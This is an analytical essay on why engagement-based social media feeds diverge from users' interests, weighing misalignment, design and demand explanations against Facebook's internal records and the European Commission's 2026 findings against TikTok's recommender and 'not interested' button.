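A company that sells advertising earns money from time spent in the app, whether or not that time is a good guide to what users value. Advocates of the design view therefore doubt that companies optimise for engagement by mistake. When the European Commission accused TikTok in November 2026 of breaking EU law with its recommender, an official said the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

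Product teams also choose to add many of the features that keep people in an app, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. These features have no objective function, so a badly specified objective can't explain them. Insiders at Meta and TikTok have described similarly deliberate choices about borderline content, though documents support only part of their accounts.

Facebook's own records also support this view. Its data scientists reported in 2019 that angry reactions were concentrated on misinformation and toxic posts, but the company kept a positive weight on those reactions until September 2020. Ignorance is a better explanation for the original weight than for the delay in removing it.

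However, companies also get results they didn't want. Zuckerberg expected the 2018 change to strengthen ties between friends, but many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. Facebook then needed three years of internal research to find out what effects its objective was having, which suggests it didn't understand that objective perfectly. Lerman's conclusion is still close to the design view, because she wants policymakers to change the incentives that "make misalignment the path of least resistance" for platforms that compete for attention.

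### What people choose to look at

Zuckerberg made the demand argument in 2018, when he compared the appeal of borderline posts to that of tabloids and cable news. Several studies support him. In the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues studied, more than half of the political tweets expressed anger. On YouTube, automated accounts copied real people's viewing histories and then followed recommendations, and the videos they played were less partisan than the ones those people watched.

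Demand doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the same public can make different things popular. Lerman recounts an experiment called MusicLab, in which participants listened to songs by unknown artists. When a list ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few songs dominated, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. Its quality, measured in a control group without the ranking, poorly predicted its success.

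The ranking created hits that the participants' tastes alone can't explain. A weaker form of the demand view is still consistent with this result, because a feed might always promote some quarrel, even if which one varies. But Facebook's changes to its weights are evidence against even that version, since they altered what the same public saw.

People also want incompatible things. Someone who asks a feed for fewer dieting videos and then watches the next one to the end has expressed two conflicting wishes. The company's formula determines which wish counts for more, so user demand alone doesn't explain what the feed shows.

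### Misaligned with whom

The misalignment and design views conflict less than they seem to, because their advocates often have different parties in mind.

| Party | What the party wants from the feed | How far engagement-based ranking provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in the moment | Something that holds their interest | Mostly |
| Users, on reflection | Posts they would ask for | Partly, and poorly for political tweets in the Twitter audit |
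| Communities | Posts and visitors that fit their norms | Largely by chance, since the published predictions don't cover local norms |
| Engineers | Progress on the targets they have been set | Usually, though some of Facebook's staff objected to the results |
| Shareholders | Revenue that lasts | Usually in the short run, less certainly over years |

A feed can be misaligned with its users because it is well aligned with its shareholders. Russell's argument concerns users and society, while critics of the business model mainly describe the feed's alignment with shareholders, so both can be right about the same feed.

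The shareholders' row is the most useful for predicting what a company will do unprompted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions grow longer as a platform makes its content more tempting, until the user abruptly leaves the platform. A company in that position has an objective misaligned with its own interests, and better information would give it a reason to change. If users stay, the company has no such reason, however much they regret the time they spend.

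Communities are in a weaker position than users. An unhappy user can leave, and the loss appears in the company's figures, but a subreddit whose moderators are exhausted may go on producing comments for months.

### Whether better measurement would be enough

The three views make different predictions about two practical questions.

| View | Would better measurement be enough? | Would a company adopt a better objective that costs it nothing? |
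|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes in the simplest version, no in Lerman's | Yes |
| Design | No, because the company could ignore the result | Possibly, but not once it has a price |
| Demand | No, because people would still choose the same material | Few such objectives exist, because people would use the new feed less |

Lerman rejects three popular remedies. More behavioural data won't help if behaviour is a biased guide to what people want. Transparency doesn't protect users either, because someone who knows exactly how a feed works can still find it hard to stop using. She also argues that more accurate predictions may make matters worse.

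In the earlier example with usefulness V and provocation P, greater accuracy magnifies the objective's effect, good or bad, so whether she is right about accuracy depends on how much harm provocation does. When provocation was very harmful, selecting the top 1% of posts by actual engagement produced an average community value of −0.9. A model whose predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with engagement would choose less engaging posts, and the loss would be about half as large. When provocation did little harm, raising that correlation from 0.5 to 1 would increase community value from about 0.75 to 1.5.

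Lerman recommends measuring something other than behaviour, by asking people for their reflective preferences and tracking their well-being over time. But she doubts that adding such measures to an engagement formula can protect everything of value. She argues that some things, including a diversity of views and the stability of people's preferences, require limits on optimisation itself.

Unlike a fixed limit, a penalty in the ranking formula can stop working when the model gets better at finding videos that hold a viewer. Suppose a feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time, and the company subtracts 10 seconds from the score of every dieting video. Dieting videos that would hold a viewer for 20 seconds then score 10 and rank below other videos that score 15. If the model later finds dieting videos that would hold her for 30 seconds, they score 20 and fill the feed again. A rule that allows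 at most three dieting videos in every 50 would still hold.

For a given set of predictions, a company can often choose a penalty that produces much the same feed as a limit. It has to keep raising the penalty as the predictions change, but it can keep the same limit. Like demotion, a limit has the weakness of relying on a classifier to recognise dieting videos.

Lerman overstates the case against adding terms to the objective. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty for changing users' preferences largely prevented the change, and Lerman cites the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as promising evidence that different rankings can reduce polarisation. These results are evidence that the approach can work, though they don't show that a penalty would keep working for years in a commercial feed.

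### Whether a company would accept a free improvement

Facebook's removal of the angry weight is close to a test of the second question. Users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. That counts against the demand view, which implies that people would have used Facebook less. It also counts against the most cynical version of the design view, because the company did make the change. But proposals to reduce the weight had been circulating for more than a year, and the company waited until somebody could show that the change wouldn't reduce activity.

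TikTok offers a more troubling example of that kind of proof. Martin reports that an internal TikTok review, disclosed by Bloomberg, described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld some design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from the company.

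The review doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. It does indicate that TikTok had recognised the problem and built something to address it, so an inability to notice what the feed was doing can't be the whole explanation. A control group is the standard way to test whether a safeguard works, but withholding a safeguard from a tenth of all users is much harder to justify than withholding a new layout.

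Most improvements reduce engagement or revenue, so whether a company makes them depends on how much it is willing to lose. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was willing to test a change to the treatment of reshares but not to launch it if it materially reduced interactions. The law can make companies accept larger losses, within limits. Suppose a redesign would cut a company's revenue by 2% every year. A single fine of 6% of annual turnover, the maximum under the EU's main law on platforms, would cost as much as three years of the redesign. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. The law also allows periodic penalties while a breach continues, which makes delay more expensive.

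### A law about risk and design

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. A company can therefore break the Act even if every post it shows is legal and its engineers intended no harm.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither job properly. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the addictive features as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It describes TikTok's screen-time tools as too easy to dismiss and its parental controls as requiring time and skill from parents. The Commission wanted TikTok to change "the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective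 breaks and adapting the recommender.

TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the case as a massive test for the Act, with implications for all platforms.

The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A person who opens an app 30 times a day may love it or may be trying to stop using it, but defenders of engagement-based ranking treat such figures as evidence that people like the product.

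In July 2026 the Commission told Meta to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, according to the Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). US authorities have pursued similar complaints through the courts. In September TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay the state at least $100 million and introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether TikTok's design had caused harm.

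Time limits reduce how much of a feed someone sees without changing what the feed selects. A teenager who gets an hour a day of videos about extreme dieting may be better off than one who gets three, but the ranking works the same way for both. EU officials made a similar comparison when they said the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their next case.

### Viewing time and the "not interested" button

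On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a separate preliminary finding about how TikTok ranks its main feed. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such enforcement action anywhere. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in a subject by recommending more and more of it. The subjects of concern include sadness, isolation and body image.

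Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin, as examples. They argue that videos that look harmless individually can harm a vulnerable person who sees hundreds or thousands of them. A filter that judges one video at a time can't detect this cumulative harm.

The finding about user controls is the most direct evidence here of a feed bypassing a user's stated limit. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's preliminary view is that the algorithm weighs viewing time more heavily than users' explicit requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed. Officials said that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed also helps only briefly.

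TikTok doesn't publish the formula, but the effect of pressing "not interested" could wear off. Suppose dieting videos hold a user for 25 seconds on average and other videos hold her for 15. Suppose also that pressing the button subtracts 30 from the score of dieting videos, and that this penalty halves every day.

| | Penalty | Score of a dieting video | Score of another video |
|---|---|---|---|
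| Before pressing | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Just after pressing | 30 | −5 | 15 |
| One day later | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Two days later | 7.5 | 17.5 | 15 |

The dieting videos return two days after she pressed the button, although she hasn't changed her mind. If she watches them, her viewing data will confirm the model's prediction that they hold her attention.

It can be reasonable for a platform to let the effect of a "not interested" button fade, because the user may have disliked only one video, not the whole subject, and interests change. But the platform could ask what she meant or let her choose how long the request should last. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might want it to last indefinitely, and might press the button because she knows she will watch the next video if it appears.

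In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, pressing the button is a decision by the deliberate self, while viewing time mostly reflects the impulsive one. The platform can't claim it lacks data about what the user wants, because she has supplied it. A subreddit's unwritten norms, by contrast, aren't among the inputs at all, so better measurement might help with them. In the TikTok case, if the Commission is right, the company already has the measurement and gives it too little weight.

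That seems to favour the design view, but an engineer may not have chosen the low weight on "not interested" directly. If people who press the button often go on watching similar videos, a model trained to predict viewing time will learn that a press is weak evidence about what they will watch. Its prediction would be correct, but the user would still get the videos she asked not to see, so the system would be misaligned with her stated preference. People would still have chosen viewing time as the target, and they could override the prediction once they knew its effect.

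### How firm the November finding is

The Commission had unusual access. Officials told journalists that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. TikTok had identified some of the same problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that it hadn't analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place.

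According to NDTV Profit, TikTok said the Commission's claims "are fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that it gives users direct and intuitive control. The company hasn't yet had a chance to answer the evidence in full. The public summaries also lack the figures needed to judge the dispute, such as how often dieting videos reappear after someone presses the button.

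The claim about harm to mental health is also harder to prove than the claim about the button. People who already feel low may seek out sad videos, so low mood and sad videos could be linked even if the videos did no damage. The same difficulty applies to the evidence Lerman cites from short-video platforms that recommenders show people at risk of eating disorders more videos related to extreme dieting. A randomised test in which some people's requests to see less had a lasting effect would better show whether the videos cause harm.

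The finding is narrower than the headlines about "rabbit holes" might suggest. Asked whether similar mechanisms could radicalise people, an official replied that the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* (“The European Commission accused TikTok of having an algorithm that is addictive to users”), a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage. The case also protects individual users, not communities, so even if TikTok acted on every press of the button, a group could still receive a crowd of visitors who did not know its rules.

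### What the Commission wants changed

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Dropping viewing time would be the largest change. Every user watches videos, but many rarely like one or press a button, so the system would have much less data about them. It might then recommend what is popular with everyone, or rely more on likes and comments, which are also engagement. Someone who likes dieting videos could still end up with a feed full of them, but the system would no longer recommend more videos just because a person kept watching similar ones.

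Giving more weight to explicit preferences would most help the users who express them. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues drew on concluded that few users touch the controls over their feeds. EU law already lets users choose a feed without personalised recommendations, but an official said at the November briefing that only 0.2% of TikTok users do so, according to 24 Chasa. Most people may prefer the personalised feed, or may not know that they have a choice. Either way, almost all TikTok users still get the default feed despite their legal right to opt out, which is a reason to regulate the default as well.

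In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a platform could add a survey term with so little weight that it barely changes the order of posts, then argue that it no longer relies on engagement alone. A rule about the ranking's results, such as how quickly a subject must disappear after a child asks not to see it, would be harder to satisfy without changing what children see.

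The November finding isn't a final decision. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. An earlier part of the same investigation, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments instead of a fine, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). If a similar agreement covered the feed, someone would have to check that the "not interested" button had started to work.

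Officials have kept their testing methods secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to pass, which is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law. But this means that neither TikTok's users nor researchers who might want to repeat the test on Instagram or YouTube can check the method.
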